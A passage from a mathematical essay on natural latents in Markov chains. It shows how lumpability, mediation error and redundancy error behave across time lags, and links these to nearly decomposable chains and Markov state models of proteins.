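| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The partition is strongly lumpable because states in the same block have the same probability of moving to each block. This is trivially true for state 1, which is alone in its block. The system never leaves {2, 3, 4} or {5, 6} once it has entered, so every state in those blocks stays in its block with probability 1, whatever the probabilities of the moves within the block.

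Answering questions about nearby times still requires the microstate. If the system is in state 6, it must move to state 5 and then usually returns, so the probability that it will be in state 6 two steps later is 0.9. Someone who knew only that the system had been in {5, 6} for a long time would say 0.47.

In Wentworth's version of the failure, a simplified model replaces the state at the intermediate step with a representative of its block. If state 6 represents {5, 6}, the model treats the system as being in state 6 after one step, and so predicts state 5 after two. It gives the true outcome, state 6, a probability of zero.

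Mediation holds approximately for distant times because state 5 occasionally repeats, which disturbs the alternation. If one copy of the chain starts in state 5 and another in state 6, they are almost always in opposite states at first. But each repeat shifts one of them by a step, and eventually the starting state makes almost no difference. After 50 steps, the probability of being in state 6 is 0.471 for the copy that started in state 5 and 0.476 for the one that started in state 6.

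Long after a start in state 1, the system is equally likely to be in {2, 3, 4} or {5, 6}. The mediation error of the macrostate is then the average of the errors for the two blocks, in bits:

| Lag | Error within {2, 3, 4} | Error within {5, 6} | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.585 | 0.751 | 0.668 |
| 2 | 0.085 | 0.546 | 0.316 |
| 10 | below 0.0001 | 0.089 | 0.045 |
| 20 | below 0.0001 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
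| 50 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

The block itself supplies another 1 bit of shared information at every lag. By lag 50, it accounts for nearly everything that the two microstates have in common. Wentworth concludes that we can replace every microstate with its block and still answer questions about pairs of microstates that are far enough apart. (Whether the later microstate also reveals the earlier block is a separate matter. A system in state 2 may once have been in state 1.)

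Lumpability alone doesn't produce this result. If state 5 always led to state 6, the partition would still be strongly lumpable, but the system would alternate between the two states forever. The present state would then determine every later state, and the error within {5, 6} would be 1 bit at every lag.

Grouping states by their long-run behaviour does not always produce a lumpable partition either. For example, we can add a state 7 that stays put with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to state 2 or 5 with equal probability. States 1 and 7 lead to the same distribution in the long run, so Wentworth's rule puts them in one block, and that block mediates well at long lags. But the system leaves the block with probability 0.5 from state 1 and 0.1 from state 7, so the partition is no longer strongly lumpable.

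## Redundancy over time: whether later states record the macrostate

With X_t and X_{t+k} as the two parts, the redundancy error is H(Z_t | X_{t+k}), the uncertainty about the old macrostate that remains when we know the new microstate. It is zero exactly when all the possible starting points of each later microstate lie in one block. Strong lumpability doesn't guarantee this because, in the terms Romanello and colleagues use, it constrains the flows out of the states in a block, while redundancy depends on where the flows into each state come from.

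Wentworth's six-state chain, from *Example Markov Chain*, illustrates the difference. Its blocks {1}, {2, 3, 4} and {5, 6} are strongly lumpable. If all six states are equally likely at the start, the macrostate has 1.46 bits of entropy. With the illustrative probabilities used earlier, a system in state 3 after one step must have started in {2, 3, 4}, but a system in state 2 has a one-in-five chance of having started in state 1. The redundancy error is 0.31 bits at lag one. It rises to 0.65 bits at long lags, when every system that started in state 1 has moved into one of the other blocks. If no system started in state 1, the error would be zero at every lag, because a system that starts in either of the other blocks never leaves that block.

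### Conserved, cyclic and random macrostates

A conserved macrostate is always redundant over time, since X_{t+k} determines Z_{t+k}, which equals Z_t. A macrostate that changes by an invertible rule is redundant too. If a lamp cycles through green, amber and red, one colour per step, its present colour determines its colour at any earlier time.

Parity can behave like the lamp. Suppose each step picks one of 1,000 fair coins at random and turns it over. The parity of the number of heads then switches at every step, so the earlier parity can be worked out from any later arrangement. Over short gaps, parity mediates badly because successive arrangements differ by only one coin. But after 5,000 steps, the earlier and later arrangements share less than 0.00001 bits of information beyond the parity. Parity is therefore a nearly perfect natural latent between distant moments, even though it can't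 be recovered from any half of the coins at a single moment.

Most macrostates change at random, and the error then has two components:

H(Z_t | X_{t+k}) = H(Z_t | Z_{t+k}) − I(Z_t; X_{t+k} | Z_{t+k}).

The first term is the uncertainty about the earlier macrostate, Z_t, that remains once we know the later one. The second is the extra record, meaning anything else in the later microstate that helps us infer Z_t.

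If the macrostate is exactly lumpable, the extra record is zero and the error is H(Z_t | Z_{t+k}). At stationarity this equals H(Z_{t+k} | Z_t), because Z has the same entropy at both times. The redundancy error then equals the randomness in the macrostate's own evolution over k steps.

This covers all lumpable macrostates of a reversible chain whose microstates all have positive stationary probability, because weak lumpability implies strong lumpability in such chains, and strong lumpability implies exact lumpability. Crane and colleagues restate the first implication, which is a 1958 theorem of Burke and Rosenblatt. When the macrostate is the number of heads among 1,000 coins and we toss one coin again at each step, the redundancy error rises from 1.5 bits at lag 1 to 4.8 bits at lag 100 and 5.9 bits at lag 1,000, close to the macrostate's full entropy of 6.0 bits.

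The extra record can also be large. In the random-to-top shuffle, successive top cards are independent, so the new top card leaves all 5.7 bits of uncertainty about the old one. But the old top card is now second in the pack, unless the shuffle picked it again, which has probability 1/52. The full order of the pack therefore leaves only 0.14 bits of uncertainty about it.

We can find the redundancy error at longer lags by tracking the position of the original top card, which is what Crane and colleagues call "follow the lady". They point out that this position is strongly lumpable for any shuffle that moves cards by position, regardless of their faces. In the random-to-top shuffle, the error is the entropy of the position, which is 0.37 bits after two shuffles and eventually approaches 5.7. In the top-to-random shuffle, the top card is exactly lumpable, so there is no extra record and the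 error is 5.7 bits from the first step. The top card isn't a natural latent in either shuffle, since it mediates badly even in random-to-top, where it is nearly redundant at lag one.

### When every microstate can reach every other

When every microstate has positive probability at time t, the general existence condition implies that an exact natural latent between X_t and X_{t+k} exists if and only if every two microstates have k-step distributions that are either identical or disjoint. Disjoint distributions have no possible later microstate in common.

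Mediation requires microstates with the same value of the latent to have identical k-step distributions. Redundancy requires microstates with different values to have disjoint k-step distributions, because the later microstate must determine the value. Conversely, if every pair of microstates has identical or disjoint k-step distributions, we can group microstates by distribution, and the group label is a natural latent.

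Suppose every microstate can reach every microstate, including itself, in exactly k steps. Then no two microstates give disjoint distributions for X_{t+k}, so an exact natural latent between times t and t+k exists only if these distributions are all identical. In that case, X_{t+k} is independent of X_t and the latent is a constant. The chain therefore has no non-trivial exact natural latent between these times, however many lumpable partitions it has. If X_{t+k} depends on X_t, even a constant fails because it doesn't mediate between them.

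Allowing the latent to be noisy doesn't help. Csirmaz proves that a latent with exact stochastic redundancy has the same distribution throughout each connected block of the table of possible pairs (X_t, X_{t+k}). If the table has only one block, the latent carries no information about either microstate.

This argument requires only that the table be connected, not that every pair be possible. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (2025) makes this distinction for pairs of variables in general. The distinction matters for systems that change a little at a time. When we toss one of 1,000 coins again, each arrangement can lead to only 1,001 of the 2^1000 arrangements. But two arrangements that differ by one coin share possible successors, since each can stay as it is or change into the other. A series of one-coin changes joins any two arrangements, so the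 table is connected. The coins therefore have no non-trivial exact natural latent even at lag one, although the number of heads, its parity and the pair of counts for the two halves are all strongly lumpable. The same result holds for any irreducible chain in which every state can be followed by itself.

The errors can still be tiny, as they were for the noisy copy of a bit. A two-state chain that switches with a probability of one in a million has no exact natural latent, but its state mediates exactly between successive times and has a redundancy error of 0.00002 bits.

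### A microstate that stores earlier macrostates

A macrostate that changes at random can still be an exact natural latent if the microstate keeps a record of it. Let Z be a fair bit that switches with probability 0.1 at each step, and let the microstate contain both its present and previous values:

X_t = (Z_t, Z_{t−1}), X_{t+1} = (Z_{t+1}, Z_t).

Z is strongly lumpable because its next value depends only on its present one. X_t and X_{t+1} both contain Z_t, so Z_t is redundant. Apart from Z_t, X_t contains only the previous value of Z, and X_{t+1} contains only the next. These two values are independent given Z_t because Z is a Markov chain. Z_t is therefore an exact natural latent between successive times.

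At lag two, the later microstate is (Z_{t+2}, Z_{t+1}), which no longer contains Z_t. The redundancy error rises from zero to 0.47 bits, the uncertainty that one random step creates. No other non-trivial latent can be exact at this lag, because each of the four microstates can reach all four in two steps.

A longer memory postpones the failure but creates a different one at short lags. If the microstate holds the present value and the three before it, the errors of Z_t in bits are as follows:

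| Lag | Redundancy error | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0 |

At lags one and two, the two microstates also share values from before time t, which Z_t doesn't determine, so the exact natural latent is the whole string of values they share. At lag three, they share only Z_t. At longer lags, the later microstate no longer contains Z_t. In general, if each microstate stores m earlier values, Z_t is an exact natural latent at lag m and at no other lag.

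### Reading the same function at both times

In the first of these examples, we read Z_t from the first entry of X_t but from the second entry of X_{t+1}. Suppose instead that a single function f has to recover the latent from both microstates. If f is an exact natural latent at lag one, it must be strongly lumpable.

Redundancy with a single function requires f(X_t) = f(X_{t+1}) with probability 1, so f is conserved. From every microstate of positive probability, the chain then stays in the same block with probability 1, which makes f strongly lumpable. The proof doesn't use mediation.

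A function of the state can have the same value at times more than one step apart without being lumpable. For example, a system that always swaps state 1 with state 3 and state 2 with state 4 returns to its starting state every two steps, so every function of the state has the same value at times t and t+2. But the blocks {1, 2}, {3} and {4} aren't lumpable, since state 1 leads to {3} and state 2 leads to {4}.

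If f also mediates at lag k, and every microstate has positive probability, lumpability does follow. Because f repeats every k steps, the block at time t+1 is the same as the block at time t+k+1. That later block depends on X_t only through X_{t+k}, which is independent of X_t given Z_t. So given the present block, X_t adds no information about the next one. The macrostate then moves through its values in fixed cycles that each repeat after k steps.

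For a macrostate that changes occasionally, the approximate form is

I(X_t; Z_{t+1} | Z_t) ≤ H(Z_{t+1} | Z_t).

The left side of the inequality is the lumpability error. The inequality holds because the microstate can't add more information about the next macrostate than the current macrostate leaves out. For example, if a two-valued macrostate has a 1% chance of changing at each step, whichever value it has, its lumpability error is at most about 0.08 bits.

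This bound is small only if the redundancy error at lag one and the extra record are both small, because at stationarity they sum to H(Z_{t+1} | Z_t). For example, the macrostate could be the hour on a twelve-hour digital clock that advances by one minute per step. The clock's next reading determines its present one, so the redundancy error is zero. But the hour changes on one step in 60, so the current hour leaves 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the hour at the next step. Knowing the minute removes all of that uncertainty, so the hour isn't lumpable, and its lumpability error is as large as the bound allows.

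### Conserved quantities as eigenvectors

Let f assign a number to each microstate, and let P be the transition matrix. Then Pf is the function that gives, for each present microstate, the expected value of f one step later. If f is conserved, this expected value is the present value, so

Pf = f.

A conserved quantity is an eigenvector of the transition matrix with eigenvalue 1. Such an eigenvector isn't always a conserved quantity, because its average can stay the same while individual values change. *A Noether Theorem for Markov Processes* (Baez and Fong, 2012) gives a three-state example. A discrete-time version is a gambler who has one coin, stakes it on a fair bet and then stops with either none or two. The number of coins isn't conserved, although its expected value is always one.

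Baez and Fong prove that f is conserved if the expected values of both f and f² stay the same from every starting state. The expected squared change from a microstate x is

E[f(X_{t+1})²] − 2f(x) E[f(X_{t+1})] + f(x)² = f(x)² − 2f(x)² + f(x)² = 0.

The squared change in f can't be negative, so its average is zero only if f never changes. The gambler fails this test because the expected square of f rises from 1 to 2.

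If every microstate has positive stationary probability, the second condition is unnecessary. At stationarity, the average squared change in f is 2E[f²] − 2E[f · Pf], which is zero whenever Pf = f. This argument does not apply to the gambler's first state, which has zero stationary probability because the gambler never returns to it.

State 1 of the six-state chain is similar. The probability of ending up in {2, 3, 4}, as a function of the current state, is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. Its value is 1 in that block, 0 in {5, 6} and ½ in state 1, so it separates Wentworth's three blocks. But it isn't conserved, because its value changes from ½ to 1 or 0 when the system leaves state 1. This is why the blocks are lumpable but not redundant when the system may start in state 1.

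Other eigenvalues describe quantities that change. The bit that switches with probability 0.1 has eigenvalue 0.8, and the correlation between its values k steps apart is 0.8^k. The parity of the coins that always turn over has eigenvalue −1, so it changes at every step without losing any information. In a finite chain, exact redundancy at every lag requires eigenvalues of absolute value 1, because the contributions of all the others shrink to zero as the lag grows.

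Baez and Fong also describe conserved quantities without eigenvectors, using a graph that joins two states whenever a transition between them is possible in either direction. A quantity is conserved exactly when it is constant on each connected component of this graph. In the six-state chain, state 1 links the other two blocks, so only constant quantities are conserved.

The same picture applies to redundancy between any two parts, whether or not they are moments in time. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* describes a process that repeatedly discards the value of one part and redraws it from its distribution given the others. With two parts, each draw moves along a row or column of the table of possible pairs. The table's connected blocks are therefore the connected components of this resampling chain, and they define both the largest redundant variable and the chain's conserved quantities.

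The post's example is a coin and a written record of how it landed. If the record is always right, either can be reconstructed from the other, and resampling preserves the result forever. If the record is wrong one time in ten, a round that resamples both changes the coin with probability 0.18, and after ten rounds less than 0.0001 bits of information about the original result remain. Large systems can lose information in the same way but much more slowly, often over a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

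## Time-scale separation: when both hold approximately

As the lag grows, a macrostate's mediation error can't increase and its redundancy error can't decrease, because each further step can only remove information about the starting microstate. A macrostate that changes at random can therefore be a good natural latent over time only if the lag is much longer than the time the system takes to mix inside a block and much shorter than the time it takes to switch between blocks.

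Wentworth and Lorell give this case, without numbers, as one of their intuitive examples of natural latents. They suppose that a chain's state has two components. Over T steps, one almost certainly keeps its value, and the other is approximately ergodic, meaning here that its final value is nearly independent of its initial one. The conserved component is then almost certainly the same in the first and last states, and those states are nearly independent given it.

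How small the redundancy error is depends on how many values the macrostate has. If it has m values and differs between the two times with probability δ, Fano's inequality limits the error to

h(δ) + δ log2(m − 1),

where h(δ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ. A 1% chance of a change gives at most 0.08 bits for a macrostate with two values, and at most 0.18 bits for one with 1,001 values.

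### A slow bit and a fast bit

Suppose the microstate is two independent bits, each equally likely to start as 0 or 1. At each step, the slow bit flips with probability 0.001 and the fast bit with probability 0.25. Neither bit affects the other, so both are strongly lumpable.

A bit that flips with probability p has a different value k steps later with probability ½(1 − (1 − 2p)^k). If the macrostate is the slow bit, the mediation error is the information that the fast bit carries about its own later value, and the redundancy error is the uncertainty about the old slow bit given the new one:

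mediation error = 1 − h(½(1 − 0.5^k))

redundancy error = h(½(1 − 0.998^k))

For the fast bit, the two numbers change places. The table gives all four errors in bits:

| Lag | Slow bit, mediation | Slow bit, redundancy | Fast bit, mediation | Fast bit, redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.189 | 0.011 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.038 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.0000007 | 0.080 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
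| 100 | about 0 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | about 0 | 0.99 | 0.013 | 1.00 |

The slow bit's total error is lowest at lag 4, at 0.04 bits. If the slow bit flipped a thousand times less often, the lowest total error would be about 0.00016 bits, at lag 8. By lag 1,000, the slow bit still mediates between the two microstates, but so does a constant, because the microstates share only 0.013 bits of information.

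The fast bit has no window in which both conditions hold approximately. Its earlier value is hard to recover after a single step, and it never accounts for the information that the slow bit carries from one time to the other. Both bits are exactly lumpable, so the difference between them is due to speed.

### Nearly decomposable chains

Simon and Ando (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, studied systems whose variables form groups, with strong links within each group and weak links between groups. They showed that such a system behaves like a set of independent subsystems combined with an aggregate system that has one variable per subsystem. This separates short-run from long-run dynamics, and they used the result to justify ignoring weak links when studying one part of an economy at a time.

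We can write the transition matrix of a Markov chain as P = P* + εC, where P* keeps the system within its block and εC adds rare moves between blocks. In *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, Shpak, Stadler and colleagues restate the theorems that divide the resulting motion into stages. Until time T0, the system is settling toward local equilibrium within its block. Between T0 and a later time T1, it is in local equilibrium and moves between blocks are negligible. After T1 those moves matter, but each block stays close to its local equilibrium, so a matrix of transition rates between blocks describes the motion well. Finally, the whole system approaches its global equilibrium.

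These stages correspond to the two conditions on a natural latent. Before T0, the earlier block can be inferred from the later microstate, but the block doesn't account for everything the two microstates share, so redundancy holds without mediation. Both conditions hold between T0 and T1. After T1, mediation still holds, but redundancy weakens. Shpak and colleagues describe the same sequence as a system that is at first decomposable but not aggregable, then both, and later nearly aggregable but no longer decomposable.

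The question was whether evolving populations behave this way, with genotypes as the states and each fitness peak and its surroundings as a block. A wide range of fitness landscapes met the condition, at least trivially, when genotypes changed only by point mutation and at a low enough rate. Under genetic recombination, the condition seemed hard to meet.

The window can be narrow even when the links between blocks are weak. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) related the approximation's accuracy to both the strongest coupling between blocks and how far each block is from splitting further. A block that nearly splits in two takes a long time to reach local equilibrium, which raises T0.

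The eigenvalues of the transition matrix show where the window lies. A chain with m separate blocks has the eigenvalue 1 repeated m times. Weak coupling between the blocks moves all but one of these slightly below 1, while the eigenvalues that describe mixing within blocks stay further from 1. A window requires a small spectral gap (the distance from 1 to the second-largest eigenvalue), so that switching between blocks is slow, and a much larger drop after the m-th eigenvalue, so that mixing within blocks is fast.

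For the two bits, the eigenvalues are 1, 0.998, 0.5 and 0.499. An eigenvalue λ corresponds to a relaxation time of −1/ln λ steps, which is about 500 steps for 0.998 and 1.4 steps for 0.5. The useful lags lie between these two times. Geiger notes that the signs of the slow eigenvectors can also identify the blocks. Here the eigenvector for 0.998 is positive for one value of the slow bit and negative for the other.

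*On spectral gap decomposition for Markov chains* (2025) covers results that relate the gap of a whole chain to the gaps within and between its blocks. One of them applies to reversible chains without negative eigenvalues: the gap over two steps is at least the smallest gap inside any block times the gap of the chain between blocks. For the two bits, this lower bound is about 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001, and the true two-step gap is 0.004. The inequality also implies that if a chain mixes quickly inside every block but its overall gap is tiny, the slow motion must be the switching between blocks.

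Geiger describes a method for finding communities in a network that accounts for both ends of the time window. The microstate is a random walker's position on the network, and the macrostate is the walker's community. The method groups nodes whose transition probabilities over T steps are similar, so the exact starting node within a community matters little after T steps. It seeks as many communities as possible while requiring that the walker stay in its community from one step to the next with at least a chosen probability, which limits switching.

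### How far a macrostate is from lumpable

The two-bit example is unusual in being exactly lumpable. In most nearly decomposable chains, microstates near the edge of a block are more likely to leave it than the block's other microstates, so the blocks are only approximately lumpable. There are several ways to measure the deviation from exact lumpability, and their results can differ by many orders of magnitude.

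The most direct measure compares two microstates in the same block by their total probabilities, or rates, of moving into each block. A partition is τ-quasi-lumpable if these totals never differ by more than τ. A small τ can allow a large overall difference when there are many blocks. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) gives an example with two states in one block. The first always moves to a state g. The second moves to g with probability (1 + τ)/(1 + (n + 1)τ) and otherwise to one of n other states. The rates into each destination differ by at most τ, but with τ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the second state moves to g only 1% of the time.

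Another approach, used in *Edge-based mean-field approximation of dynamics on networks via approximate lumping* (2026), chooses the transition rates between blocks that minimise the sum of the squared differences over all microstates. This amounts to averaging over the microstates in each block with equal weights. Equal weights are suitable if the microstates in a block are equally likely, as they are when each block contains the arrangements of a mean-field magnet with one value of the magnetisation. They would give very inaccurate rates if the blocks were the magnet's two directions, because most arrangements of 1,000 spins have a magnetisation close to zero, and a magnet with coupling b = 1.5 is almost never in one of them. The averaged model would change direction about once every 80 steps, whereas the real magnet takes of the order of 10^53 steps.

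Information measures avoid this problem because they weight each microstate by how often the system visits it. Geiger, Petrov and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Kullback-Leibler Aggregation via Information Bottleneck*, start from the Kullback-Leibler divergence rate between the true sequence of macrostates and the best Markov model of it. This is roughly the number of bits per step that one would need to correct the model's predictions, and for a stationary chain it equals

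H(Z_{t+1} | Z_t) − H(Z_{t+1} | all earlier macrostates).

The second term is hard to calculate, so they replace it with H(Z_{t+1} | X_t), which is never larger. The result is an upper bound on the divergence rate, and it is the lumpability error used throughout:

e = I(X_t; Z_{t+1} | Z_t).

The two agree when the chain is strongly lumpable, since both are then zero. They come apart when the macrostate's own history doesn't contain the information that the microstate would add. The table compares three macrostates from earlier examples, with the last two columns in bits per step:

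| Macrostate | Largest difference in block sums | Divergence rate | e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks of the altered four-state table | 0.4 | 0 | 0.062 |
| Blocks of Geiger and Temmel's four-state chain | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.19 |
| Direction of the magnet at b = 1.5 | 0.25 | below 10^−45 | below 10^−45 |

The divergence rate cannot show that the first macrostate is weakly but not strongly lumpable. The magnet's direction scores poorly in the first column because that column gives the worst microstates full weight, however rare they are. The quantity e is the most convenient of the three for questions about natural latents, because it is one of the terms in the mediation error at lag one.

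A small change to the calculation gives a measure of mediation instead. In both versions, one turns the Markov model of the blocks back into a chain on the microstates, which the literature calls lifting, and finds its divergence from the original chain. Geiger and colleagues use the original transition probabilities to choose a microstate within the next block, and the divergence is e. An older method that Geiger's survey describes chooses it from the stationary distribution instead. The divergence is then

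I(X_t; X_{t+1}) − I(Z_t; Z_{t+1}) = I(X_t; X_{t+1} | Z_t) + I(Z_t; X_{t+1} | Z_{t+1}).

The first term on the right is the mediation error. The second is the extra record, the information the new microstate gives about the old macrostate beyond what the new macrostate gives. For the top card in the random-to-top shuffle, e is zero and this second divergence is 219.9 bits. If a macrostate is strongly lumpable and the chain is reversible, the extra record is zero and the divergence equals the mediation error.

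### How the error grows with the lag

A small lumpability error at one step could in principle build up over many. For a stationary chain, it grows at most in proportion to the lag:

I(X_t; Z_{t+k} | Z_t) ≤ k e.

The proof takes a few lines. The microstate tells us at least as much about the whole sequence of later macrostates as about the last one alone, and we can learn that sequence one step at a time:

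I(X_t; Z_{t+k} | Z_t) ≤ Σ I(X_t; Z_{t+j} | Z_t, ..., Z_{t+j−1}),

where j runs from 1 to k. Each term in the sum is a difference between two entropies:

H(Z_{t+j} | Z_t, ..., Z_{t+j−1}) − H(Z_{t+j} | X_t, Z_{t+1}, ..., Z_{t+j−1}).

Dropping all the macrostates except Z_{t+j−1} can only increase the first entropy. Adding X_{t+j−1} to the conditions can only reduce the second, and makes everything earlier irrelevant because the microstates form a Markov chain. Each term is therefore at most

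H(Z_{t+j} | Z_{t+j−1}) − H(Z_{t+j} | X_{t+j−1}) = e,

with the same e at every step because the chain is stationary.

The mediation error also includes the microscopic term, the information that the positions within the two blocks share. Together they give

mediation error at lag k ≤ k e + I(X_t; X_{t+k} | Z_t, Z_{t+k}).

Redundancy has a similar bound. Let s = H(Z_{t+1} | Z_t) be the randomness the macrostate gains in one step. Over k steps it gains at most ks, so the redundancy error is at most ks. Since e is never larger than s, the two errors sum to at most 2ks plus the microscopic term. A macrostate that rarely changes and whose blocks mix quickly is therefore an approximate natural latent over a suitable lag, even if we don't know in advance that it is lumpable.

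The bound can be loose when the slow bit depends on the fast one. Suppose the slow bit flips with probability 0.002 when the fast bit is 1 and never flips when the fast bit is 0. The average flip probability is still 0.001, but e is now 0.001 bits, so the bound on the macroscopic term at lag 10 is 0.01 bits. The actual value is about 0.0003 bits, because the starting value of the fast bit affects only the first few steps. The redundancy error is still about 0.08 bits.

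The bound is nearly exact when microstates in the same block don't mix. Suppose a block contains two equally likely microstates that almost never change into each other, and only one of them can leave the block, with probability 0.001 per step. When the system is in this block, knowing the microstate adds 0.0005 bits about the next macrostate and 0.005 bits about the macrostate ten steps later. But the two microstates also stay distinct within the block, which adds almost a full bit to the mediation error. So the growth of e matters most where mediation has already failed for another reason.

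Michel and Siegle consider the harder task of predicting the distribution over all the microstates. They run a Markov model of the blocks for k steps and then divide each block's probability among its microstates in fixed proportions. They prove that the total absolute error grows by at most a constant per step. This constant can be positive even for a strongly lumpable chain, because the actual proportions within a block may change while the model's predictions for the blocks remain exact.

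Without further assumptions, an existing error bound cannot be improved for nearly decomposable chains, whose blocks interact very little. *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain* (2025) gives a nearly decomposable chain for which the bound is already tight.

### Markov state models of molecules

Chemists look for this window when they simulate proteins. A simulation tracks the position of every atom, but the interesting events, such as folding, are rare jumps between long-lived shapes. A Markov state model groups the simulated configurations into a manageable number of states and estimates the probability of moving between them over a chosen lag.

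The *LiveCoMS Roundtable* (2026), a discussion of two decades of these models, lists the usual steps. Researchers describe each configuration by features such as distances between atoms, reduce these to a few slowly changing variables, divide the result into states, and count the transitions between them. To choose the variables, the number of states and the lag, they can optimise a variational score, which is higher for models that capture the slow processes.

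The lag must again be neither too short nor too long. In a solid that conducts lithium, for example, each ion rattles around one site for a while and then hops to another. The site is the macrostate. *Bridging Atomistic and Mesoscale Lithium Transport via Machine-Learned Force Fields* (2025) explains that if the lag is too short, rattling dominates and the hops between sites don't look Markovian. If it is too long, the model misses the faster processes. *Markov state models revisited* (2026) notes that no single lag may suit every state, partly because each state of a large molecule contains many smaller energy basins.

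To find the lower end of the window, researchers plot the implied timescales against the lag. If λ(τ) is an eigenvalue of the model estimated at lag τ, its implied timescale is −τ/ln λ(τ). For a true Markov chain, this timescale is the same at every lag. For a flawed macrostate, it usually rises with the lag before levelling off. Suppose a macrostate gives the wrong value for the slow bit from the earlier example one time in ten, independently at each step. Its implied timescale is 2 steps at lag 1, 21 at lag 10, 155 at lag 100 and 408 at lag 1,000. The true value is 500. The shortest acceptable lag is where the plateau starts.

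The second common check is the Chapman-Kolmogorov test. Researchers estimate a transition matrix at lag τ and raise it to successive powers to predict the transition probabilities at lags 2τ, 3τ and so on. They then compare these predictions with probabilities estimated directly from the simulation at those lags.

*Unveiling the Conformational Dynamics of the Histone Tails Using Markov State Modeling* applies both checks to the loose ends of the proteins that DNA winds around. The implied timescales of the five slowest processes were roughly constant at lags above 5 nanoseconds, so the models use a 5-nanosecond lag. *A Hydrophobic Cluster Modulates Long-Range Allostery in the TRMT2A RNA Recognition Motif* compares models of an RNA-binding protein with four to eight macrostates and chooses six, at a lag of 10 nanoseconds. The alternatives either failed the Chapman-Kolmogorov test or were too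 coarse.

The folding of a small protein, HP35, allows a rough estimate of the redundancy error. *Markov-Type State Models to Describe Non-Markovian Dynamics* uses a simulation of about 300 microseconds with about 30 folding events. It describes each configuration by 42 contact distances, sorts the configurations into 547 microstates and lumps these into 12 macrostates, using a lag of 10 nanoseconds. If the protein unfolded about as often as it folded, it switched about 60 times in 30,000 lags, or with probability 0.002 per lag. A macrostate that recorded only whether the protein was folded would then have a redundancy error of at most about 0.02 bits at that lag.

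The usual tests don't measure mediation, so nothing comparable is available for it. The Chapman-Kolmogorov test compares predicted macrostates with observed ones, so the top card in the random-to-top shuffle would pass it even though it fails mediation. A molecule that mixes quickly within each macrostate should come far closer to satisfying mediation, but confirming this would require checking whether the starting configuration within a macrostate still helps predict the later configuration.

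*On finding optimal collective variables for complex systems* (Zhang and Schütte, 2024) comes closer to such a check. A collective variable is a low-dimensional function of a molecule's full configuration, the continuous counterpart of a block label. Zhang and Schütte show that the best one minimises the relative entropy between the full transition probabilities and those of a simplified process that depends on the variable. They also bound the resulting errors in the slowest timescales and in the transition rates between long-lived states. Their criterion uses full configurations, whereas the Chapman-Kolmogorov test uses only the labels.

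### A slow variable can be stored in one place

The fast variables in these examples may or may not carry information about the slow ones. Nicoletti and Busiello (2025), in *Stochastic processes with multiple temporal scales*, study systems of continuous variables on several widely separated timescales. With three groups, from the fastest x_1 to the slowest x_3, the distribution at time t is approximately

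p(x_1 | x_2, x_3) p(x_2 | x_3) p(x_3, t).

Only the last factor changes with time. The fast variables have already settled into the distribution that the slower ones impose on them, so their earlier values add almost nothing to a prediction once x_3 is known. This is why the slowest variables mediate between distant times. Nicoletti and Busiello measure how strongly the timescales are coupled with a matrix of the mutual information between variables on different timescales.

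In the two-bit example, the fast and slow bits have zero mutual information. If they are in different regions, the slow bit therefore fails redundancy across space by a full bit, no matter how rarely it flips, like the frozen left bit in the earlier toy chain.

A coupling between two regions can make a slow bit a natural latent across them as well. Suppose each region contains 15 fast bits, and at every step each fast bit is redrawn independently so that it matches the slow bit with probability 0.9. One fast bit leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the slow bit, but all 15 in a region leave only about 0.0002. The slow bit is then a very good natural latent across the two regions, because either region nearly determines it and the fast bits are independent given its value. This property comes from the noisy copies in each region, so the bit would have it even if it flipped with probability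 one half at every step.

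## Natural latents that are not lumpable

A variable with a copy in each of two regions is redundant over those regions, however it behaves over time. The slow bit with noisy copies was also a Markov chain, but neither redundancy nor mediation requires this. A macrostate can be an exact natural latent over two regions at every moment without being even weakly lumpable.

### One shared bit and two unshared ones

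Region 1 holds two bits, B and N. Region 2 holds a copy of B and another bit, M. At each step, both copies of B change to B XOR N, so B flips exactly when N is 1. N then keeps its value with probability 0.9, and M takes the result of a fresh coin toss. If B, N and M start as independent fair tosses, they are independent and fair at each later step.

Both regions contain B, so the redundancy error is zero. Once we know B, only N can still vary in region 1 and only M in region 2. N and M are independent, so the mediation error is zero too.

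But B can't predict itself. The present B gives no information about N, so it leaves the next B as uncertain as a fair toss, whereas the microstate determines the next B exactly:

I(X_t; B_{t+1} | B_t) = H(B_{t+1} | B_t) − H(B_{t+1} | X_t) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

No macrostate with two values can have a larger lumpability error.

B's past also helps predict its next value. If B has just flipped, N was 1 and probably still is, so B stays the same at the next step with probability 0.1. If B has just stayed the same, it does so again with probability 0.9. B is therefore not Markov even from the stationary distribution, and by Kemeny and Snell's theorem no other starting distribution makes it Markov.

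The last two values of B predict the next one as well as its whole history does, because they determine the previous N and earlier values add nothing. Geiger and Temmel call a macrostate strongly k-lumpable if its last k values do this for every starting distribution, always with the same probabilities. B is strongly 2-lumpable by their test, because H(B_{t+2} | B_{t+1}, B_t) and H(B_{t+2} | B_{t+1}, X_t) are both 0.47 bits.

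Whether lumpability fails also depends on the time step. Two flips cancel out, so B differs from its present value two steps later only if N changes in between. This has probability 0.1 from every microstate, so B is strongly lumpable when observed every second step. Squaring the matrix of one-step probabilities for B gives a 50% chance that B has its present value two steps later, but the actual chance is 90%.

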